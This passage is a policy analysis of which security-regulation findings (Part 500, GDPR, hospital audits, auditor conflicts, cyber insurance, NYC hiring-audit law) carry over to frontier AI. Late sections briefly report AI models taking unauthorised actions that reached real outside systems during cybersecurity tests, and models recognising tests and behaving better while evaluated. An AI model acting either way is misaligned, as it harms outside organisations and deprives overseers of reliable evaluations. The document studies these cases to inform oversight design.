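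North American grid operators must follow security standards known as NERC CIP, which are meant to keep attackers from disrupting the power supply. Such disruptions are so rare that counting them would reveal little about whether the standards work, so a researcher would have to test the operators' systems directly. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard that looked at technical security among Norwegian grid operators and found that certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, had mixed effects.

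### What distinguishes the rules that seem to have worked

Part 500 and the GDPR have the most favourable results. The table compares them with the two statutes for which Grindal found no effect.

| Rule | Names specific measures | Yearly certificate to the regulator | Main enforcer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 500 | Many | Yes | The department that licenses the firms | About 27 fewer breaches in a year |
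| GDPR | Few | No | National data-protection authorities | About 60% fewer stolen datasets |
| Massachusetts law | Several | No | State attorney general | None detected |
| HITECH | Few | No | Federal health department | None detected |

Naming specific measures does not separate the successes from the rest, since Massachusetts names them and the GDPR mostly leaves the choice to the organisation. The combination that Thaw recommends does not separate them either, because Part 500 and Massachusetts both have it. Massachusetts requires a written programme, specific measures such as encrypting laptops, and notice of breaches.

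There is still a practical case for including some specific measures. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 certificates but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five basic Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it shows that an organisation can be certified for managing risk and still lack basic protections.

Enforcement is a more promising explanation. Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain the results. New York's department supervises its firms continuously and can threaten their licences, while an attorney general usually hears of a business only after something has gone wrong. European authorities gained the power to impose very large fines. If penalties explain the New York result, the threat alone must have been enough, because the department did not bring its first case under Part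 500 until July 2020. HITECH is harder to explain this way because it also raised penalties, but the increase in reporting may have hidden its effect.

The GDPR may instead have worked because organisations had less data to lose. With two favourable results and so many differences between the rules, nobody can say which feature mattered. Grindal proposes a useful next test based on a model law that closely resembles Part 500, drafted by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state insurance regulators. States have adopted it on different dates, so researchers could compare insurers in states that have it with insurers in states that don't.

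## Compliance on paper and who checks it

A firm can have a written security plan, a signed certificate and a clean audit report and still be easy to break into. Regulators mostly see the documents, so they can mistake good paperwork for good security. Researchers have the same problem and have had to infer from other evidence when compliance exists only on paper. The evidence on who should check compliance is somewhat stronger, although the best experiment comes from pollution control.

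### Why firms comply on paper

Suppose a rule requires a hospital to close the computer accounts of staff who leave. Writing a policy costs almost nothing. Carrying it out across forty separate systems costs $200,000 a year in staff time, and the hospital expects to save $60,000 a year by having fewer breaches. The work therefore has a net cost of $140,000 a year, and it pays the hospital to do it only if

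chance that someone discovers the neglect × penalty > $140,000

If the penalty is $1 million and the yearly chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty is $50,000 a year, and the hospital will write the policy but not carry it out. If the chance is 20%, the expected penalty is $200,000, and doing the work costs the hospital less than that. The regulator could get a similar result by keeping the chance at 5% and raising the penalty to $3 million. But an inspector who reads only the policy will never discover the neglect, no matter how often they visit.

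The hospital also controls much of what an inspector sees. It writes the risk assessment, decides which systems to include and often judges for itself whether a requirement applies. The compliance office may believe in good faith that the technical staff follow a policy they have never read.

Organisational researchers call this symbolic adoption, which means adopting a practice to win the approval of regulators, customers or peers without making it part of daily work. In substantive adoption, the practice changes how people work. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compare a symbolic adopter to a house with an alarm sticker and no alarm. Burglars do avoid houses with stickers, so the sticker may work for a while. They expected hackers to learn over time to recognise similarly empty signals of security.

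### Two hidden groups of hospitals

To test this, Angst and colleagues assembled records on more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. For each hospital and year, they noted whether there was a publicly known breach (938 in all) and how many of ten security technologies the hospital used, from antivirus software to iris scanners.

Nobody had recorded whether the hospitals used these technologies properly, so Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that assumes the data come from several groups whose members are unknown. They chose two groups. In each group, the chance of a breach has a starting level in 2005 and a rate of change, and both can depend on the number of security technologies. Fitting the model to the breach records gives estimates of these levels and rates, along with each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. A hospital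 with no breaches in nine years will almost certainly fall into the safer group, while one with breaches in 2010, 2012 and 2013 will probably fall into the riskier one.

Angst and colleagues separately looked at which hospitals were in the riskier group. Theories about organisations had led them to expect symbolic adoption at seven kinds of hospital: older, smaller, for-profit, religious and teaching hospitals, those in small chains, and those slow to take up new technology. Six of the seven expectations held, but teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the safer group. Because the results mostly matched their expectations, they call the riskier group symbolic adopters and the safer group substantive adopters.

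In both groups, hospitals with more security technologies were no less likely to have a breach. Among the symbolic adopters, risk grew faster over the years at hospitals with more technologies, while among the substantive adopters this extra growth was small enough to be chance. Angst and colleagues conclude that security spending works better where a hospital integrates it into its routines. But the estimates of extra growth for the two groups are 0.06 and 0.02 on a logarithmic scale, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01, so the difference between them could also be chance.

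Angst and colleagues also conclude that the benefits of substantive adoption took at least a year to appear, because staff need training and new systems disrupt old routines. The two groups had about the same risk in 2005. In 2006 the substantive adopters were 1.5 percentage points safer, and the gap grew every year until it reached 38 points in 2013. The explanation is reasonable, but the timing depends on 2005, when the breach database was new and the study has only 9 breaches, compared with 202 in 2006. Angst and colleagues got similar results when they left 2005 out. But without that year, the data include no period before the benefit appeared.

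The 38-point gap also implies that the symbolic group was very small. Only 2.1% of hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013. If the model fits that year, each hospital in the group had at least a 38% chance of a breach, so the group could include at most about one hospital in twenty. At that size, it would account for nearly all of the year's breaches. Surely more than one hospital in twenty engages in ordinary box-ticking.

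The riskier group may instead reflect how Angst and colleagues counted breaches. When a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most chains share an index of patients. An earlier study by Kwon and Johnson used the same databases without this rule and found 234 breached hospitals up to 2010, compared with 515 for Angst and colleagues. Under their rule, repeated breaches at one chain would put many hospitals in the riskier group at once. For-profit hospitals had about 80 times the odds of being in that group (interval 6 to 1,100), and a few for-profit chains with bad records could explain this.

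The study is therefore weak evidence that paper compliance causes breaches. The model sorted hospitals by their breach histories, so the riskier group was bound to have more breaches, whatever the reason. The adoption type is a label for a group the model inferred, and nobody visited the hospitals to check it. The study better supports the more modest point that an inspector learns little from counting a hospital's security products. Miller and Tucker's finding that hospitals with encryption had more publicised losses also supports this point.

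### Hospitals that attested

After 2009 the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to "meaningful use" of the records, which included protecting the data. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required hospitals to attest "YES" on its 2019 form that they had conducted or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed security updates as necessary and corrected the deficiencies they found.

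Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage of these standards with similar hospitals that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. The attesting hospitals soon had fewer breaches by outsiders, but did not improve further in the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

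If attestation had been only paperwork, these numbers should not have moved. The early rise in accidents could mean that staff struggled with new systems, or that hospitals doing their first serious risk analysis discovered mistakes they used to miss. Only the first would be bad for patients. Hospitals chose whether to attest, though, and matching can't control for management that already took security more seriously. Still, this is moderate evidence that a signed statement can change conduct when money depends on it and it covers specific actions.

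*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, was less encouraging. It concluded that compliance did not affect actual security in hospitals with mature security operations, although breaches did hurt their compliance. Compliance at these hospitals may result from good security without adding to it. The study measured perceived compliance, so hospitals that overrated themselves would have made the result less reliable.

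### What an inspector can look for

An inspector on site can see things that never reach a researcher's database. These signs are inferences from the cases in this literature, and their reliability is untested:

- **Exceptions to a control.** A company may require multi-factor authentication but leave it switched off for some old accounts. The inspector should ask for the list of exceptions, since a firm that has no such list probably hasn't looked.
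- **Staff who can't carry out the plan.** Angst and colleagues mention untrained employees and security systems that don't connect to anything else as marks of symbolic adoption. Asking a nurse to report a lost laptop tests the procedure better than reading it.
- **Records with no failures.** A plan in daily use produces missed deadlines, corrections and arguments about cost. A spotless log may mean that somebody filled it in just before the inspection.
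- **Findings that led to nothing.** If three yearly assessments list the same weakness, the firm is assessing its risks without managing them.
- **Measurements that bunch just inside the limit.** Honest readings near a limit usually fall on both sides of it.

A firm can learn to fake any of these once it knows what inspectors look for, so they work best as reasons to investigate further.

### Who chooses the checker

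| Checker | Who chooses and pays | Usual evidence | What weakens the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | The firm | Its own records | Nobody outside looks until something goes wrong |
| Auditor hired by the firm | The firm | Documents and access that the firm provides | A strict auditor may lose customers |
| Insurer | The firm, through its premium | Answers to a questionnaire | Thorough checks cost more than competing insurers want to spend |
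| Government inspector | The state | Visits, tests, reports and complaints | Too few staff or too little legal power |

Self-attestation is the cheapest of these, and its value depends on the consequences of signing a false statement. Part 500 had a favourable result, but the department's close supervision may have contributed more to it than the yearly certificate did.

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment with factories in Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

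For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then cut their pollution.

Random assignment makes this far stronger evidence than any of the hospital studies, and it covers every step from the audit to the harm. It doesn't show that payment alone was the problem, because the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work at the same time. Repeat checks are harder to apply to security, because two competent auditors can reasonably disagree about whether a firm's defences are "appropriate", whereas a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the readings.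 They would work best for requirements with a definite answer, such as whether every laptop is encrypted. The same conflict of interest arises wherever a firm picks its own auditor, including when AI developers hire outside reviewers.

### Why insurers did not become inspectors

A cyber insurer pays when a client suffers a breach or other attack, so in theory it has good reason to check the client's security. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the hope was that insurers would learn from claims which protections worked and offer discounts to firms that adopted them, much as fire insurers encouraged sprinklers.

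The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers mostly did not give discounts for better security. They sent each client a long questionnaire asking whether the firm encrypted its data, updated its software and had a plan for incidents, but did not examine its computers. A firm can truthfully say it encrypts its data even if the encryption is badly set up. Most insurers then based the premium on the firm's revenue and industry. If two shops of the same size pay the same premium, the one that spends an extra $30,000 on security gets none of it back from its insurer.

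Schwarcz and Wolff give several reasons for this. Firms did not report many of their incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers also avoided collecting detailed accounts of incidents, because customers suing the breached firm might obtain them. A thorough inspection requires expensive specialists, and an insurer competing for clients in a growing market has little reason to pay for them.

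The think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* supports the same diagnosis, noting that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' claims. Insurers did sometimes require particular protections, such as multi-factor authentication. Both analyses are well-informed histories, but neither measures the effect of insurance by comparing breaches at insured and uninsured firms. The mechanism is still persuasive, because premiums that don't depend on a firm's security can't reward the firm for improving it.

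Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability insurance for AI to go the same way, and argue that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers. An employee of a start-up that helps insurers cover AI risks replied in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that the outcome is still open, though outside verifiers could end up just ticking boxes. Insurers would be better off if a law gave them reliable incident data, which cyber insurers lacked for most of their history.

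### Government testers and inspectors

Government inspectors don't depend on the firm for their next contract, but they have had mixed results in security. The need for testing arose in the 1960s, when people began to share computers and American defence agencies worried that users would read each other's secrets. According to Stewart Baker's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, many experts decided that the answer was to set security standards and test products against them. Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), calls the result "at best a partial success".

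The most ambitious American scheme was the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, under which the NSA evaluated commercial products. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how government and industry invested heavily in the scheme and then largely abandoned both it and its underlying model of security. Independent, expert testing was evidently not enough. Software companies constantly revise their products, and a certificate covers only the version tested.

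An international scheme, the Common Criteria, later moved the testing to commercial laboratories, which the product's maker chooses and pays. Its designers knew this created a conflict of interest. A government body licenses the laboratories and issues the certificates, but it relies on the laboratories' reports. This is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, with a licence as the main safeguard.

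In Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarizes eight case studies including Baker's, experts agreed that early decisions about a testing regime are hard to scale down or undo. They also noted that cybersecurity and bank supervision often use tests to learn about risks, while aviation and medicine use them to decide whether a product may go on sale. When a test can't block a product, the firm has less reason to stage a good result but also less reason to fix what the test finds.

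Inspecting an organisation's everyday conduct may work better than testing a product once. Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Levin, who found that American hospitals were more likely to adopt quality-management programmes in earnest when an accreditation body actively inspected them and enforced its rules. That evidence comes from management practice, not security.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, is the broadest comparison of security regimes. It examines seven American regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and concludes that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied fully and gaps in security were more frequent. This finding rests on case studies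 and interviews, and concerns whether firms adopted the measures, not whether they had fewer breaches. Still, paper compliance is probably more common where rules are strong but verification is weak.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched several ways to make AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse, and rated each one.

| Approach | Who verifies | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
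|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Government inspectors and testers who try to break in | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | An outside assessor | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | An outside assessor, with review by a committee | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody in particular | Low | Low |

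The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. The government-enforced version would also protect whistleblowers and take their reports. This is a cheap addition that deserves more attention than it usually gets, because employees already know whether the written plan matches what happens at work, so auditors don't have to find out from scratch.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

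New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants has had to hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit results online and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply.

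For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for the audits as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found only 44 published reports, covering 116 audits.

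These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some use no such tool, and others may have sent the notice by email or posted the audit where nobody could find it. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit, so they can count the ones that comply but not the ones that don't. This uncertainty is called "null compliance."

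When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. That employer did change its conduct, but its website has nothing posted, just as it would if it were violating the law.

Employers also had a good reason not to publish. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, while evidence of bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Yet only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began. Most likely,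 employers published the good results and withheld the bad ones, though the researchers could not rule out mistaken measurements or unusually fair tools.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by waiting for complaints. Thomas DiNapoli, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to his announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants rarely complain about software they don't know about, and the department received only two complaints.

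The comptroller's auditors also repeated one of the department's checks. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies. This suggests that much of the failure was in the department's checking. Only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. The city council is also partly responsible, because it gave the department no power to demand records from an employer that publishes nothing.

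The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. But under Local Law 144, an employer with no published audit can still say that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than the interview, and the department will have trouble disproving this.

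## Which findings carry over to AI

Even if New York's Part 500 reduced breaches at financial firms, legislators can infer from it that a similar law would reduce accidents at AI companies only if whatever made the rule work also exists at frontier developers. No study has identified what made it work.

Security rules had whatever effect they had in conditions that AI rules may not share:

- Outsiders attacking the firm caused much of the harm.
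- Regulators oversaw thousands of firms.
- Experts knew which basic protections worked.
- Firms could detect many of their own failures.
- Firms could identify the victims and warn them.
- Losses were frequent and mostly small.
- Technology changed slowly enough for rules to keep up.

Some of these were only partly true of security, and where AI differs, the difference sometimes makes a rule more likely to work.

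### Is security a good guide?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an economic analysis of AI supply chains, notes that incentives in security and AI can have a similar structure, which is one reason to use security as a guide. A shop that loses its customers' data suffers only part of the harm, and so does a developer whose model helps a criminal. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's attempts to break AI systems, adds that the work of making AI safe will never be finished. Training makes a model harder to misuse but can't rule misuse out, so developers have to keep finding and repairing weaknesses, as security teams do.

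Schwarcz and Wolff want AI reporting to start without the delay seen in federal cyber reporting. California passed its breach-notification law in 2002, but Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, after years of hoping that insurers would collect the data. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, disagrees with them about insurers but also supports transparency rules. Trout calls breach-notification laws a success because they made incidents harder to hide, which led firms to work on preventing harm. The state studies support this only weakly, since they found a small fall in identity theft and no clear change in breaches. The stronger argument for these laws is that they produced data, without which researchers would have had very little to study.

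Critics reply that security and safety are different problems. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), security analysts ask how to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety analysts ask how the system may harm those surroundings. Developers who borrow security terms without applying the same rigour can give a false sense of assurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) found no perfect analogue for AI and looked to medicines, food, finance and transport. This supports using several industries as guides, but it doesn't show that any one of them is a better guide than security in every respect.

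The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, received comments on both sides. NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) describes three views:

- **Security and privacy rules should not be a model for AI.** NTIA does not identify who held this view or explain their reasons.
- **Existing rules can already cover AI.** USTelecom, a trade association, was among those who argued that years of legal interpretation had made them consistent and predictable. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, pointed to existing schemes for certifying auditors.
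- **Governments can extend security practices to AI.** The AI developers Anthropic and Microsoft suggested red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Google DeepMind suggested paying people who report flaws. Another commenter wanted a version of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the system that gives each known software flaw a standard name.

NTIA came closest to the last view. It concluded that AI policy could build on existing security institutions but would also need new approaches, and that some measures should be mandatory, depending on the risk. These comments are better evidence about convenience than about safety, because predictable rules and certified auditors can make compliance easier even if the rules don't prevent breaches. The developers also proposed measures they could take without a law.

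### California's use of history

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the course of an industry. One of their cases is the early design of the internet. The first networks served a small community whose members trusted each other. By 1976, researchers had already documented 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988, a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, reached 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The government prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they were much harder to remove once the internet became a commercial network.

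Bommasani and colleagues' other main cases concern concealment. Tobacco companies obscured what their own research showed about smoking, and energy companies publicly contradicted their own climate models. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that outsiders should verify what AI developers report about safety. They also use pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts to show that an industry can thrive under regulation.

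These cases show that waiting to regulate can be harmful. They don't show how often early rules succeed, because the three main cases are failures to act in time, the three shorter ones are successes of regulation, and none is an early rule that failed. The Orange Book, the abandoned product-testing scheme, would have been an obvious example of one, since it was already running when the Morris worm spread.

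Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge important differences. Developers can test an AI model in isolation and control its release more closely than the internet's designers could. People can protect themselves by wearing a seat belt or quitting smoking, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society.

### Attackers, customers and the models themselves

Security rules mainly protect a system from outsiders, although lost laptops and employees' mistakes also cause many breaches. With AI, harm can also come from customers who misuse a model and from the model's own conduct. In 9 of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

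Theft of a model is an ordinary security problem, so the findings on security standards apply to it directly. They apply less well to misuse, because strong login rules won't stop a criminal who has a valid account. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the rules requiring banks to verify who their customers are offer a closer match for controls on how people use a model after its release.

A model's own conduct could be easier to regulate than burglary, because the developer trains the model and can restrict its access. Trout expects AI risk to involve fewer adversaries who adapt to defences, unless the models scheme against their developers. But a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Security offers little guidance on this problem,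 because a firewall doesn't behave differently when inspected.

A security rule is less likely to work for AI if its definitions are copied unchanged. India's cyber rules require reports of events such as unauthorised access. They wouldn't cover a biased AI system that consistently gives one group of customers worse telephone service, an example from *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds more generally that an AI incident, however severe, may trigger no reporting duty if it involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment.

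### A handful of developers

The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out in 2023 that only a handful of companies compete at the leading edge of AI. This is the difference that most favours AI rules. An agency with 100 inspectors can spend about eight working days a year on each of 3,000 firms, or assign ten full-time inspectors to each of ten firms. New York's close supervision of financial firms may explain the favourable result for Part 500, and a regulator of frontier developers could supervise them even more closely.

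Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, show the value of better access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the company also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

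This case involves one developer that volunteered for review, so it shows what inspectors could do with good access, but not that a law would give them that access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their non-public information.

Having few firms also creates problems. The developers employ many of the people who understand the technology, which makes the regulatory capture that Thaw describes more likely. Some leading developers are Chinese and largely outside the reach of an American state. Pesticide rules and building codes work within borders, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but software crosses them easily. Thousands of other firms use AI without developing it, and New York City's difficulty in finding out which employers used hiring software is the better guide to regulating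 them.

### Which protections work

A rule that requires good protection works only if somebody knows how to provide it. Trout notes that cyber insurers eventually agreed on some lasting requirements, including multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. AI has few equivalent measures. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) see little consensus on how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

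The contrast is smaller than it first appears. Schwarcz and Wolff also report that insurers often lack good evidence about which security measures work best. The Israeli survey suggests that basic measures help, but it probably overstates how much. Nobody has managed to fix some old security weaknesses either, such as those in BGP, the system that directs traffic between the internet's networks.

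A prescriptive rule is less likely to work for AI than for security, and it may require developers to keep using a measure that does little. A management-based rule lets the developer choose the measure, but there may not be an adequate one to choose. The developer could then only delay or restrict the model, and a duty to write a plan doesn't guarantee that it will.

Protecting models from theft is an exception, because known measures such as access controls apply, though companies can still fail to use them. In an IBM study that Schwarcz and Wolff cite, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. The study covered companies in general, so the figures may not describe frontier developers.

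### Detecting failures and warning victims

A disclosure rule works only if the firm knows that something went wrong. Retailers probably miss many of their breaches. Frontier developers have an advantage because they can record what their models do on their own computers, but someone still has to search the records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which a model had entered real outside systems. It found three but missed a fourth, from January, which came to light in August after the company began assembling transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

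Harm outside the developer's computers is much harder to detect. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. A developer that lets anyone download its model usually can't see how people use it. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that AI has no globally accepted standard for what counts as an incident, whereas security has shared classifications such as CVE. Disclosure rules are therefore likely to work better for a model's behavior inside the company than for its misuse elsewhere.

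Warning victims is also harder with AI. A breached firm usually has a list of the people whose data it lost, and they can freeze their credit files once notified. Anthropic could notify the organisations whose systems its models had entered. But a person deceived by a cloned voice may not know which company's model produced it, and nobody can identify the future victims of an AI-assisted attack to notify them.

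A regulator or another developer can do more with a report. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so a warning about one model can protect several. But reports help only if they have some content. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites a 2020 inspector general's report, which found that many companies had joined a federal program for sharing cyber threat information but few had shared anything useful.

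### Rare and very large losses

Data breaches happen every day, and most are small. Some AI harms follow the same pattern, including scams and fake intimate images, for which Bommasani and colleagues report clear evidence. The state AI laws mainly target disasters that have not happened. Penalties and lawsuits work less well against disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could buy a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average, the safeguard would save society $1 billion a year but save the company only $100 million, because the company can lose no more than it is worth. A company that considered only its own money would therefore refuse to pay $300 million a year for it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* likewise argues that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has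 no financial reason to care how much larger they might be. Fines in the AI laws add very little incentive. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. A fine of that size would justify spending only $1,000 a year on the safeguard.

Bankruptcy also costs a company its future profits, which may make it more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout's longer paper on the subject, discusses a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a company may take more care than is efficient if its main threat is paying for an accident, but takes too little if its main threat is poor profits. Poor profits are probably the main threat to start-ups that spend heavily to stay in the AI race, but may not be for a rich company such as Google. The paper also finds that firms tend to neglect rare disasters,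 but that older firms in industries that have already had one manage the risk better. Frontier AI is a young industry that has not yet had such a disaster.

All this makes rules that rely on penalties after the event less likely to work and strengthens the case for checks before release. Security offers little evidence on such checks, so nuclear power may be a better guide. Trout reports that in the 1970s, nuclear insurers, who had their own money at stake, estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right. This evidence comes from only one industry, and Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business.

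### Keeping pace

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involve software. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that the estimated task length for a particular model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

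New York phased in Part 500 over two years. If the trend continues, the length of tasks AI can complete will grow about a hundredfold over a period that long, and about thirtyfold between the signing of the Illinois act in July 2026 and the start of its audits in January 2028. Longer tasks don't translate directly into danger, but a list of required tests could be out of date before it takes effect.

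Security rules have also had trouble keeping pace with technology. Healey (2026) argues in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance* that regulation has to match the speed of the technology industry, and that continuous testing could replace checklists. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which finds security flaws for its clients, warns in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity* that a rule can take years to write and be irrelevant by the time it is finished. Cohen still expects baseline standards to matter for AI, as they have for other systems.

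Rapid change makes prescriptive rules and one-off certificates less likely to work for AI. It is less of a problem for duties to report incidents or give inspectors access, because those duties don't depend on a particular test.

### The findings, graded

Findings about how firms respond to rules and auditors carry over better than estimates of how much harm a rule prevented, because frontier developers write plans, hire reviewers and report their own failures much as banks do. The estimates come from identity theft and stolen data, so a legislator should not use the 6% or 60% in earlier sections to forecast the effect of an AI law.

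| Finding from security regulation | Carries over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can write a plan without following it | Well | Developers write their own safety frameworks, and outsiders find it hard to check them |
| Auditors that a firm chooses and pays may go easy on it | Well | The conflict of interest is the same, and there are few developers to work for |
| Compulsory reporting raises the number of recorded incidents | Well | Any count that relies on firms' own reports has this problem |
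| A certificate for one version of a product soon loses its value | Well | Models change at least as fast as ordinary software |
| Rules with close supervision seem to do better | Partly | Supervising a few developers is easier, but the security evidence is thin |
| Basic protections probably reduce incidents | Partly | They apply to the theft of models, but few equivalents exist for misuse or a model's own conduct |
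| Firms adopt a measure that exempts them from a duty | Partly | Developers would probably respond too, but few AI safeguards are reliable enough to earn an exemption |
| Notice to a regulator may reduce harm | Partly | A regulator can warn other developers, but the evidence concerns identity theft |
| Insurers did little to improve security | Partly | AI is also hard to assess, but the risk of a disaster gives insurers more reason to inspect |
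| Notifying victims slightly reduced identity theft | Poorly | Many victims of AI harm are unknown or have no way to protect themselves |
| Stolen datasets fell by about 60% under the GDPR | Poorly | Part of the fall may come from firms holding less data, which would not prevent most AI harms |
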